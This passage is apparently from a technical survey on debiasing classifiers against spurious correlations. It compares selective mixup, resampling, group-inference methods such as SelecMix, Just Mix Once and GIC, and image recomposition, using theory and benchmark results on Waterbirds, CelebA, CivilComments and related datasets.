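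With *C* classes, the proof assumes that the partner's class is equally likely to be any of the other *C* − 1. Then

$$\tilde p_i-\frac1C=-\frac{1}{C-1}\left(p_i-\frac1C\right)$$

Averaging the two lists multiplies each class's distance from an equal share by (*C* − 2)/(2(*C* − 1)). This factor is 0 for two classes, 1/4 for three and just under 1/2 for a large number. In practice the method picks a random example from outside the class, so common classes supply more of the partners and the factor is only approximate. The theorem still holds, because rare classes gain proportionally more than common ones and the classes keep the same order by size.

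A "same class" rule on its own does not change the class proportions, so any gain from mixup under that rule must come from the blending. This helped in interpreting one of the datasets.

### Results on the five datasets

Two of the five datasets are Waterbirds and CivilComments. The other three use the time period as the attribute, and the score is the result on the worst test period. The task in Yearbook is to classify school portraits as male or female. In arXiv, it is to sort research preprints into 172 subject categories by title, and in MIMIC-Readmission, it is to predict from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. The main difficulty in these three is a change in class proportions between training and test, rather than a shortcut.

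| Dataset | Selected pairs without blending | Effect of adding the blending |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The best rule matches group resampling | None for the best rule |
| CivilComments | The best rule improves on ERM | Harmful for the best rule |
| Yearbook | Only rules with "different class" help | Helpful with same-class pairs |
| arXiv | Improves on ERM | A further gain of similar size across rules |
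| MIMIC-Readmission | "Different class" equals class resampling | A small further gain |

On Waterbirds, the best selection rule paired images with the same background but different classes. With blending, it did about as well as resampling all four groups equally. The rules also ranked in a similar order with and without blending. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the entire gain of the best version of selective mixup on this dataset.

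On CivilComments, the same rule was clearly the best form of selective mixup, but it worked even better without the blending. None of the many variants tested beat plain group resampling, including those that added blending to it. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful.

The Yearbook dataset gives the clearest evidence for blending. Random mixup did slightly worse than ERM, but blending pairs from the same class did significantly better, even though it doesn't change the class proportions. Resampling the classes equally also helped, and combining it with same-class blending gave the best result, so the two effects seem at least partly separate.

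On arXiv, resampling all 172 classes equally greatly reduced accuracy, because the test proportions are closer to the training proportions than to equal shares. Resampling the time periods equally was a milder correction and improved accuracy. Teney and colleagues measured how far the class proportions each method used in training were from those in the test data, and found that accuracy decreased almost linearly with this distance. They also trained one model on classes in exactly the test proportions, which isn't possible in practice, and its accuracy fit the same linear trend. Blending raised accuracy by a further, roughly constant amount.

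In MIMIC-Readmission, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. Class resampling and the "different class" rule both bring its share of the training data down to about 50%, and they performed equally well. The best models combined balanced draws with random partners, which put the larger class at 64.3%, close to its share of the test data. Blending these pairs made almost no difference. The differences on this dataset are small, and even the best models reached an area under the ROC curve of only about 57%. This is the probability that the model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted, so guessing would give 50%.

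### When balancing does harm

If the selected pairs help by evening out the training data, they should help only when the test data are more balanced than the original training data. Teney and colleagues call this shift toward balance "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets. In the three datasets that track changes over time, the test classes themselves are more balanced. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shift comes from using worst-group accuracy, which gives a small group as much importance as a large one.

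They argue that many of the published gains are therefore accidental and depend on a quirk of popular benchmarks. This criticism is fair for the results on datasets with shifts over time, but it applies less to shortcuts, because someone who cares about the worst group wants small groups to count more whatever their share of the test set.

If this explanation is right, selective mixup should fail when the test data are less balanced than the training data. The Yearbook results already show some sign of this. In the first two test periods, the classes are less balanced than in the training data, and the methods that evened out the classes did worse, whereas they did better in the later periods.

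Teney and colleagues then swapped the two halves of the dataset, training on portraits from 1970–2010 and testing on 1930–1970. As predicted, the methods that had improved on ERM now did worse than ERM. This supports the explanation, but the swap also changes hairstyles, clothes and picture quality. If the reversal also occurred with same-class blending, class balance can't fully explain it, because same-class blending doesn't change the class proportions.

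Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, tested the components of Fair Mixup, a method that draws equally from a minority group and everyone else, blends examples across the two and penalises unequal predictions. In tasks predicting income and employment from census data, with up to 81 overlapping demographic groups, plain random mixup, which blends examples without balancing the groups, improved on the baseline. Balancing and the penalty made results worse.

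They measured balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, and multicalibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies within every group. These tasks contained no deliberately planted shortcut. If the training and test data had the same mix of people, balancing would also have made the training data less like the test data, and Teney and colleagues expect harm in that case.

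### What LISA's own controls add

Yao and colleagues didn't run LISA's pairs without blending. However, their results for upweighting alone come close to such a test, because their LISA runs had balanced groups. Their worst-group accuracies split LISA's gain over ERM into three steps, measured in percentage points:

| Dataset | Upweighting small groups | Adding random mixup | Using LISA's pairs instead | Total gain |
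|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +66.0 | +5.8 | +1.5 | +73.3 |
| Waterbirds | +24.3 | −2.4 | +3.6 | +25.5 |
| CelebA | +35.5 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +41.5 |
| CivilComments | +13.2 | −3.1 | +6.5 | +16.6 |

Upweighting alone gives 80% to 95% of LISA's gain, so balance is the main cause of the gain on all four datasets. LISA's small lead over upweighting on Waterbirds fits the result of Teney and colleagues.

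The gains on Colored MNIST and CelebA are harder to explain by balance alone. On these datasets, random blending added about 5 points on top of upweighting the small groups, and LISA's pairs added a little more. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped, so mixup may have helped there by keeping the network from memorising wrong labels. Teney and colleagues tested neither dataset, and nobody seems to have tried selective sampling on them since.

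The two papers disagree on CivilComments. Yao and colleagues found that LISA scored 3.4 points above upweighting, while Teney and colleagues found that blending hurt the performance of the same-attribute rule. But the two groups used different language models, and Yao and colleagues used only the same-label rule on this dataset.

LISA shows no clear advantage on data with equal group sizes. Yao and colleagues took this as evidence that LISA cancels spurious correlations, but resampling explains it at least as well, because LISA adds only blending when the groups are already balanced.

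*UMIX* (2022) had already suggested a related explanation, that random and in-group mixup perform poorly because neither gives small groups more influence on the training objective. It didn't test whether giving these groups more influence would be enough without blending.

### Limits of the experiment

For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the main runs trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, so blending could not help by changing which features the network learned. These runs also left less to regularise than full training, and Teney and colleagues limited overfitting further by stopping each run at its best worst-group validation score. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether blending keeps the model from memorising the 56 waterbirds on land.

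They repeated some comparisons with the whole network trained and report similar results. The Waterbirds comparisons used a ResNet-50 and included the best rule with and without blending. On CivilComments, they used BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model, and a single random seed. The Yearbook network was also small, and the arXiv runs used a tenth of the data.

The study also covers only the simplest form of selective mixup. Some methods add a loss term that penalizes differences between the features before and after blending, and these results don't show how such a term interacts with resampling. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) accepts that resampling often comes close to matching mixup-based methods, but also cites evidence that mixup improves the features themselves.

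How the blending is done may matter too. Korakakis and colleagues outperformed LISA by mixing rare examples into common ones but not the reverse, so blending may be able to achieve more than LISA's symmetrical version does.

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad became more cautious between versions of their paper about how much resampling explains. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that it explains "much of the improvements" in earlier work and called it the likely main cause. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote "some of the improvements". In both versions, they attribute the gains partly or fully to resampling, depending on the dataset.

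### When blending and balancing give the same classifier

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, compare the methods mathematically for a network in which only the last layer is retrained. Their first theorem shows that upweighting and subsampling have the same expected objective, the plain average of the four groups' losses, for any data distribution and any loss. This equality assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that upweighting, unlike subsampling, loses its effect in networks that fit every training example.

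The second theorem adds same-class blending across attributes, which is LISA's same-label rule. It uses almost the same Gaussian model as Yao and colleagues, with covariance Σ, class difference Δ and attribute difference δ. As in the earlier formulas for LISA, the best slopes for balanced and for blended data both have the form (Σ + *c*δδ<sup>⊤</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>Δ, up to scale, and differ only in the number *c*. Welfert and colleagues assume that class and attribute shift the features in unrelated directions, meaning δ<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δ = 0. Then for any number *c*,

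$$\big(\Sigma+c\,\delta\delta^{\top}\big)\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\Delta+c\,\delta\big(\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\big)=\Delta$$

so both slopes point along Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δ, the slope that ignores the attribute. Upweighting, subsampling and blending all reach the same worst-group error, Φ(−‖Δ‖/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖Δ‖ measures the class difference relative to the noise. ERM always does worse if the groups are unequal. For example, if the class and the attribute each shift the features by two standard deviations and 95% of examples are bias-aligned, the formulas give a worst-group error of 16% for the three remedies and 42% for ERM.

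The theorem therefore supports the resampling explanation in a setting where blending is unlikely to have any other effect, because a linear model with unlimited data can't memorise a small group. If class and attribute shift the features in related directions, the two slopes differ and the theorem no longer guarantees equal errors.

For limited data, Welfert and colleagues derive bounds on how fast each method approaches its ideal slope. With *p* features, *n* examples and *n*<sub>min</sub> in the smallest group, the squared error is of order *p*/*n* for upweighting, *p*/*n*<sub>min</sub> for subsampling and *p* log *n*/*n* + *p*/*n*<sub>min</sub> for blending. Upweighting has the smallest bound, but that bound does not account for how noisy large weights become when a group is very small. In their simulations the methods converged at similar rates, and only subsampling was clearly worse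 with very little data.

They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on validation data from three datasets. These are worst-group accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Colored MNIST (90% aligned) | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.9% | 43.3% | 85.5% |
| Subsampling | 93.0% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Upweighting | 94.6% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Same-class blending | 93.8% | 77.1% | 90.0% |

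The remedies score within 4 points of each other on every dataset, and blending never scores highest. CelebA is the most informative case because the retraining data contain a strong shortcut and ERM does badly. The Waterbirds validation set already lacks the link between bird and background, so the remedies have little to correct.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found hidden balancing in last-layer retraining methods too. Earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even on held-out data with unequal groups. In their experiments, retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. The results didn't support their initial suspicion that fresh data gave the layer better-behaved features.

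One of the methods they examined, automatic feature reweighting, uses no attribute labels for this step. It multiplies each example's weight by exp(−γ*p̂*), where *p̂* is the probability that the ERM network gave to the correct class and γ is a hyperparameter. At γ = 4, an example with *p̂* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p̂* = 0.9. Bias-conflicting examples tend to have a low *p̂*, so the formula rebalances the groups without identifying them. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the method's gain to this rebalancing.

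## Choosing pairs when the attribute is not labelled

LISA needs the attribute of every training example to choose its pairs. SelecMix and Just Mix Once, both from 2022, instead use a network's features or early mistakes to infer which examples conflict with the shortcut, and choose pairs accordingly. Both assume that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. Learning from Failure and JTT use the same assumption to reweight examples.

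### How SelecMix finds its pairs

In *SelecMix* (2022), Hwang, Lee and colleagues blend "contradicting pairs", which are two examples with the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, or with different labels but similar shortcut features. With attribute labels, selecting these pairs would amount to following LISA's two rules. Without them, SelecMix uses a deliberately biased auxiliary network to measure similarity.

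The auxiliary network turns each image *i* into a list of numbers *z<sub>i</sub>* of length one. Its training is contrastive, meaning that it pulls images with the same label together and pushes other images apart. The similarity of images *i* and *k*, relative to the rest of the batch, is

$$p_{i,k}=\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i^{\top}z_j/\tau)}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{k\in P_i}\hat p_{i,k}^{\,q}\,\log p_{i,k}$$

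where *P<sub>i</sub>* contains the other images with the same label as *i*, and τ is a scale setting. The factor *p̂* has the same value as *p*, but training treats it as a constant.

Without that factor, this is the usual supervised contrastive loss. A network trained with the usual loss first groups images by the shortcut. Later it also brings together images that share only the label, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the grouping becomes less useful. The factor slows this later change. At *q* = 0.7, a pair with ten times the similarity score counts about five times as much, so training concentrates on pairs that the network already scores as similar. Learning from Failure's loss does the same for single examples.

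One training step of SelecMix goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch, and choose the same-label or the different-label rule with equal probability.
2. For each image in the batch (the query), select a partner from the same batch. The same-label rule takes the least similar image, and the different-label rule the most similar one.
3. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and give the query the smaller of λ and 1 − λ.
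4. Give the blend the selected partner's label.
5. Update the main network on the blends and the auxiliary network on the original batch.

Most queries are bias-aligned, so a partner that contradicts the query is probably bias-conflicting. This partner makes up at least half of the blend in step 3, and 75% on average, so the result still looks like a bias-conflicting example.

Step 4 matters only for the different-label rule. Suppose the query is a waterbird on a lake and the partner is a landbird on a lake. Ordinary mixup might label the blend "25% waterbird, 75% landbird". The 25% would encourage the network to link the lake to waterbirds, which is the shortcut. SelecMix therefore labels the whole blend "landbird".

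### What SelecMix gained

Hwang and colleagues used three image datasets. In their Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits usually appears in its own colour, unlike in the two-class version described earlier. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph usually has one kind of damage, such as blur. BFFHQ contains faces, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut.

The results for the first two datasets are accuracies on an unbiased test set, and those for BFFHQ are accuracies on bias-conflicting test images. None is a worst-group accuracy. The percentages in the headings are the share of training examples that are bias-conflicting.

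| Method | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.7% | 23.3% | 42.0% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary mixup | 36.9% | 23.5% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.9% | 29.4% | 51.0% | 65.6% |
| SelecMix | 70.5% | 38.1% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
| LISA, attributes given | 60.9% | 32.7% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| SelecMix, attributes given | 70.6% | 37.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

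SelecMix outperforms the other methods that don't use attributes, and it performs almost as well when it infers its pairs as when it chooses them using the true attributes. The true attributes helped noticeably only on BFFHQ, where the auxiliary network seems to capture gender poorly. A linear classifier trained on that network's features predicted gender with only 59.1% accuracy, while guessing would give about 50%.

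These are the best scores each run reached, so they probably overstate what a user could get without unbiased data for choosing a model. The gains also shrink on more natural data. On UTKFace, another face dataset, SelecMix beat ERM by only 0.1 to 2.9 points, though Learning from Failure fell below ERM in all four tasks.

Comparing SelecMix with LISA helps show which design choices matter. Under the same-label rule, both methods give the mixed example the same label, so they differ only in the mixing weight. SelecMix's larger weight on the selected example gave it a 4.5-point lead on BFFHQ. Under the different-label rule, where SelecMix also uses a single label instead of mixing the two, the lead was 18.5 points. On Colored MNIST, with both rules in use, SelecMix's lead shrank from 9.7 points to 1.5 as the share of bias-conflicting examples rose from 0.5% to 5%.

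Other papers differ on how much weight each example should get in the mix. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) also favours the rare example. It replaces each example that its auxiliary network misclassifies with a same-class blend in which the original has at least half the weight. On text, however, Korakakis and colleagues found that mixing common examples into rare ones lowered accuracy on the rare groups. Nobody seems to have compared both mixing directions on the same images.

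SelecMix also resamples heavily, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. A BFFHQ batch has 64 faces, so when 0.5% of the training faces are bias-conflicting, about three quarters of batches contain none of them. When a batch does contain one, every query that it contradicts can select it. If the auxiliary network always found it and the two age classes were equally common, about 15% of blends would consist mainly of a bias-conflicting face, 30 times the proportion of such faces in the training data.

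With more bias-conflicting examples, the correction can overshoot. In the two-number example, if every query is paired with a contradicting partner, the shortcut's average agreement with the label falls from 0.90 to about −0.68, whereas LISA brings it to zero. A network trained on the overcorrected blends could do better by using the shortcut in reverse.

Hwang and colleagues didn't train on the selected partners without blending them, so their results can't separate the effect of blending from that of resampling. Damien Teney, a co-author of SelecMix, later studied how to separate the two effects for selective mixup in general.

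### Just Mix Once

Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, propose a method with two phases:

1. Collect the training examples that an early-stopped ERM network misclassifies, as in JTT.
2. Train again on blends of one misclassified example and one other example with the same label. The blend keeps that label.

In its second phase, Just Mix Once applies LISA's same-label rule, using whether a picture was misclassified in place of the attribute. JTT repeats each misclassified picture many times, whereas Just Mix Once mixes it with a different picture each time.

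Giannone and colleagues explain the method with a Gaussian model. Let the attribute *c* and the label *y* each be 0 or 1, and let an example from group (*c*, *y*) have a two-number representation

$$h\sim N\big((c,y),\,I\big)$$

where *I* means that both numbers have independent noise with variance 1. Blending it with an example from group (*c̄*, *y*), using weight α, gives

$$h_{\text{mix}}\sim N\Big(\big(\alpha c+(1-\alpha)\bar c,\;y\big),\;\big(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\big)I\Big)$$

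The blend resembles a sample from a group between the two real ones, such as waterbirds on 40% land. As α varies, the network sees each label with a continuous range of backgrounds, so it can't rely on a few typical ones.

Their theorem extends this to any representation in which the class and the attribute are separate factors and the attribute enters linearly. The theorem mostly restates its assumption, because the proof takes the shared class factor outside the average, and it doesn't bound the error. The Gaussian model doesn't favour blending over oversampling. Giannone and colleagues describe the effects of the two methods as similar, and Welfert and colleagues proved that same-class blending and upweighting reach the same worst-group error in a closely related model.

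On worst-group accuracy, Just Mix Once did slightly better than JTT on two of three datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Just Mix Once | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Just Mix Once, average of five runs | 87.5% | 83.3% | 72.5% |

The Waterbirds and CelebA scores in the second row come from the best of five runs. A 2021 workshop version of *Just Mix Once* reports averages that are less than 1 point above JTT on both datasets, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The MultiNLI result is uncertain too, because another table in the 2022 paper gives 73.5% for Just Mix Once and 70.6% for JTT.

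Blending did much better when Giannone and colleagues replaced the misclassified examples with the true bias-conflicting ones. JTT then fell to 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, while Just Mix Once reached 86.1% and 85.6%. The researchers suggest that JTT repeats the rare examples too often in this setting, so a lower repetition rate might have narrowed the gap.

The first phase is far from accurate. After 40 passes through Waterbirds, the network misclassified 268 training pictures, of which 115 were bias-conflicting and 153 were bias-aligned. It classified the other 125 bias-conflicting pictures correctly, so the first phase missed them.

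Like JTT, the method needs validation data with attribute labels to decide when to stop the first phase and which final model to keep. When Giannone and colleagues chose the final model by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.0% with 40 passes in the first phase and 72.9% with 20. In a wider range of runs, the lowest worst-group accuracy was 39.7%, with 10 passes.

The result also depends on the distribution of α and on where in the network the blending happens. Blending pixels with a uniform α gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, while blending at a randomly chosen layer gave 87.8%. Drawing α uniformly for half of training and from Beta(2, 5) for the other half raised this to 88.5%. The stated purpose of Beta(2, 5) is to favour the misclassified example, but the paper's formula, read literally, gives that example an average weight of only 29%. With the true groups, the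 uniform distribution did better instead, with 90.5% against 86.6%.

Pixel blending did poorly partly because the data was unbalanced. Oversampling raised the version with uniform α from 77.7% to 84.9%, but raised the best version by only about 1 point.

### When the shortcut isn't learned first

Whether a network learns the shortcut first depends on how easy and how reliable the shortcut is. In the linear model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a shortcut that agrees with the label in 95% of examples needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature to be learned faster, while one that agrees in 75% must be twice as strong.

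Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the assumption in networks that have to learn more complex features. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, in which some positions determine the label and others the shortcut. In one version, the shortcut is the product of 4 entries and the core feature is the product of 10. The network learns the shorter product first. By their analysis, this reduces the gradient towards the core feature to 4*a*(1 − *a*) times its normal size, where *a* is the share of examples in which the shortcut and core feature agree. At 90% agreement, the gradient is 36% of its normal size. JTT can identify the rare group in this version.

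The second version uses "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time because each step helps with the next. Although the shortcut involves 7 entries and the core feature 14, the network learns them at the same time, so its early mistakes give little information about the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and the true rare group as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. For JTT and a similar method called SPARE, the overlap stayed below 0.5, and upsampling the inferred group didn't improve worst-group accuracy. The result was the same on a difficult image dataset.

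Low overlap doesn't always make a method fail. Just Mix Once worked on Waterbirds, even though its figures there imply an overlap of only 0.29. The mistakes on Waterbirds may help partly by giving the rarer class more weight, as they seem to do for JTT. The staircase data doesn't offer this benefit because its two classes are equally common.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the standard benchmarks favour such methods because the shortcuts in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) raise another objection, about how many examples contain a shortcut. In Waterbirds, every background is associated with one of the classes. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards are associated with men, but most photographs contain no skateboard.

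They measure this as bias prevalence, the share of examples with a feature that changes the label probabilities by more than a set threshold. At a low threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 1 in the benchmarks, 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending. They also prove that, with two labels and two attribute values, high prevalence requires the label and the attribute to be about equally common.

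Methods with a biased auxiliary network failed in their tests when prevalence was low, probably because the network then can't classify most examples by the shortcut and has to learn the core feature from them. As a result, its mistakes indicate difficult examples of any kind.

SelecMix assumes that its auxiliary network groups images by the spurious attribute, and it could do harm if that assumption is false. If the network instead groups birds by their appearance, the different-label rule will pick a waterbird and a landbird that look alike, and the same-label rule will pick birds of one class that look different. Blending these pairs would make the birds' appearance less predictive of the label without making the background less predictive. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could increase reliance on the shortcut in the worst case, and that users have no clear way to check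 the assumption beforehand. Their main benchmarks satisfy the assumption by construction.

Even when the shortcut is easy to learn, bias-conflicting examples can interfere with training the auxiliary network because they act like mislabelled data. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) prevents the network from memorising these examples by training it only on synthetic images. A diffusion model learns the typical look of each class and generates images that nearly all follow the shortcut.

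### Mislabelled examples

A biased network's mistakes include mislabelled examples as well as bias-conflicting ones. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random would mislabel about 455 bias-aligned pictures, nearly twice the number of bias-conflicting pictures in the training set.

Label noise can ruin a method that emphasises misclassified examples, such as JTT. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on an image dataset fell from 84.6% with clean labels to 56.5% with 10% noise and 6.0% with 20%. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) found that JTT did poorly on MultiNLI even with little noise.

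Even when the first network is robust to label noise, mislabelled examples still go into the set of mistakes, because the network's correct predictions don't match the wrong labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) makes this point and therefore corrects the labels first, by comparing each example with its neighbours.

Label correction can fail when the neighbours of a rare example are mislabelled too. Jo and colleagues tested a neighbour-based method on Waterbirds with label noise only in the two bias-conflicting groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the noise in those groups rose from 10% to 60%.

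Their own method, POTER, weights each training example by comparing its features with those of validation examples that have the same label and belong to the rare groups. It doesn't use losses or mistakes. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", it looks unlike the waterbirds on land in the validation set, so it gets a low weight. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60% noise. With 30% noise across all groups, it reached 85.3%, compared with 52.2% for Group DRO.

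On Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, SelecMix stayed ahead of the methods that Hwang and colleagues compared it with, even when up to 5% of the training examples had random labels. Only 1% of examples were bias-conflicting, so mislabelled examples outnumbered them by more than four to one at the highest setting. Hwang and colleagues suspect that mixup's general resistance to noise explains the result. SelecMix still looks vulnerable to label noise in principle, because a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird is a very dissimilar partner for a waterbird on water. SelecMix would give the mislabelled image the larger weight and keep its wrong label unchanged. Hwang and colleagues didn't test the 10% to 30% noise levels at which other methods fail on Waterbirds.

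### Later methods that infer groups and mix

In *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino modify both phases of Just Mix Once. They stop training the first network when it reaches a chosen training accuracy, which they consider easier to transfer between datasets than a number of epochs. At 75% training accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10, whether the network classified an example correctly had a correlation of about 0.6 with whether the example was truly bias-aligned. An alternative version uses the network's predictions from throughout training.

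In the second phase, one part of the system learns mixing weights that make the blends hard to classify, while the classifier learns to classify them correctly. Morerio and colleagues report better accuracy than competing methods, including on Waterbirds and CelebA. Learning the weights avoids having to choose a fixed distribution for them, a choice to which Just Mix Once was very sensitive.

GIC, the group-inference method of Han and Zou, doesn't assume that the shortcut is learned first. Its search for a feature whose link with the label changes between two datasets amounts to minimising

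$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

where *â* is the inferred attribute, *y* is the label, *H* is the cross-entropy on the training data, and γ sets how much the change between the training and comparison data counts. The comparison data can be unlabelled, which lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.9 points.

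Han and Zou also combined several ways of inferring groups with several remedies. This helps to compare blending with balancing, because each row below uses the same inferred groups. EI is an earlier method that looks for groups in which the link between features and labels is as unstable as possible. The cells give worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and then CelebA:

| Groups inferred by | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Blending as in LISA |
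|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.6% / 77.2% | 79.4% / 78.5% | 83.8% / 81.5% | 82.1% / 80.6% |
| EI | 77.2% / 81.7% | 81.9% / 82.8% | 81.3% / 84.8% | 85.7% / 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2% / 82.1% | 83.5% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 87.2% | 86.3% / 89.4% |

With GIC's groups, blending beats upsampling by 2.2 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. With ERM's groups it does slightly worse than upsampling, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On CelebA, better group inference raises accuracy by more than the choice between blending and upsampling changes it, and on Waterbirds the two effects are about the same size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that other correction methods also usually worked less well with group labels inferred by SpRAy, a tool that clusters explanations of a network's predictions,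 than with true labels.

Han and Zou suggest that GIC's mistakes help blending. On CelebA, 91.7% of the faces in their error analysis were short-haired women whom GIC had labelled as men. Blending a long-haired blonde woman with one of these women weakens the link between blond hair and long hair, whereas blending her with a long-haired man might leave it intact. In resampling, the same mistakes only add women to a group that should contain men.

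GIC with blending does not clearly outperform LISA with the true attributes, which it should if this effect were large. It scores almost the same on CelebA (89.4% against 89.3%) and CivilComments (72.5% against 72.6%), and lower on Waterbirds (86.3% against 89.2%). GIC also used attribute labels on validation data to decide when to stop training.

With validation labels and no blending, POTER reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, both higher than GIC, but its 71.0% on CivilComments was lower than GIC's.

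## Changing the background or object in images

Editing an image changes one attribute and keeps the rest, which produces a counterfactual example rather than a blend of two scenes. An editor can move a waterbird from a lake to a forest, which leaves the label as "waterbird", or keep the forest and turn a landbird into a waterbird, which changes the label completely. Either way, a person or a model has to identify which part of the picture is the shortcut, whereas LISA only requires knowing that two pictures differ in the attribute.

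In the two-number example, adding a copy of every example with the shortcut flipped gives 2,000 examples, and the shortcut matches the label in exactly half of them. In the noisy version, a network that follows the core has to memorise 200 examples, while one that follows the shortcut has to memorise 1,000. Reweighting leaves these counts at 100 for the core and 50 for the shortcut, so it still favours the shortcut.

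Resampling and LISA also keep returning to the same 56 waterbirds on land, while an editor could put all 1,113 waterbirds there. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested how much this variety matters. They drew bias-conflicting images from a small pool or from one about five times as large, and made them either 1% or 50% of each batch. The scores are accuracies on an unbiased test set:

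| Pool of bias-conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST (ten colours) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| Small | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| Large | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| Large | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Two images per batch from the large pool helped more than 128 from the small one. However, the extra images were real rather than edited, so the experiment shows what perfect edits could achieve.

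### Recombining the parts of existing pictures

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, cut pictures apart and recombine them without a generator or a separate segmentation model. They find the parts with an ordinary ERM network:

1. Train the network, and select the training pictures on which its loss is low. Most of these are bias-aligned.
2. Compute an attention map for each picture, which scores how much each region contributed to the prediction.
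3. Hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on. The loss usually stays low until the hiding reaches something the network needs. Stop at the bend in the curve.
4. Take two pictures with different labels. Put the important part of one onto the remainder of the other, and fill any gap with the average colour of the batch.
5. Retrain only the last layer, on the original and the combined pictures.

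If *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 on the pixels kept from picture *i* and 0 elsewhere, and *b* is the average colour, the combined picture is

$$\hat{x}=m_i\odot x_i+(1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j+(1-m_i)\odot m_j\odot b$$

and it takes the label of picture *i*. Combining a waterbird on water with a landbird on land gives a waterbird on land.

The important part of an image is not always the core feature. MaskTune, an earlier method, hides the regions that an ERM network attends to most, on the assumption that they contain the shortcut. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that whether this assumption holds depends on the dataset. The network attended more to the bird on Waterbirds, but more to the digit on Dominoes, where each image joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time.

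*Decompose-and-Compose* trains once with the original masks and once with inverted ones, and keeps whichever model has the better worst-group accuracy on validation data. The paper's supplement reports that inverting the masks lowered this accuracy from 88.4% to 22.6% on Waterbirds and raised it from 19.6% to 89.2% on Dominoes. The method needs no attribute labels for training, but without some in the validation set it would be hard to know which masks to use.

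The method reached 92.3% on the worst group of the Waterbirds test set, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 92.3% for last-layer retraining on balanced validation data. On Dominoes it scored 89.2%, compared with 72.8% for ERM and 90% for last-layer retraining. It did worse on CelebA, scoring 81.9% compared with 88.9% for Group DRO.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain the CelebA result by distinguishing spurious parts of an image, such as a background, from spurious attributes of the object itself, such as the colour of a digit. Their method can replace only parts. In CelebA, hair colour is linked to the shape and volume of the hair as well as to the face. According to counts in the supplement, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and only 0.6% are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8%. Moving the hair to another face preserves these links. The attention maps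 also seem to have missed part of the hair, since the original and inverted masks gave nearly the same validation accuracy.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

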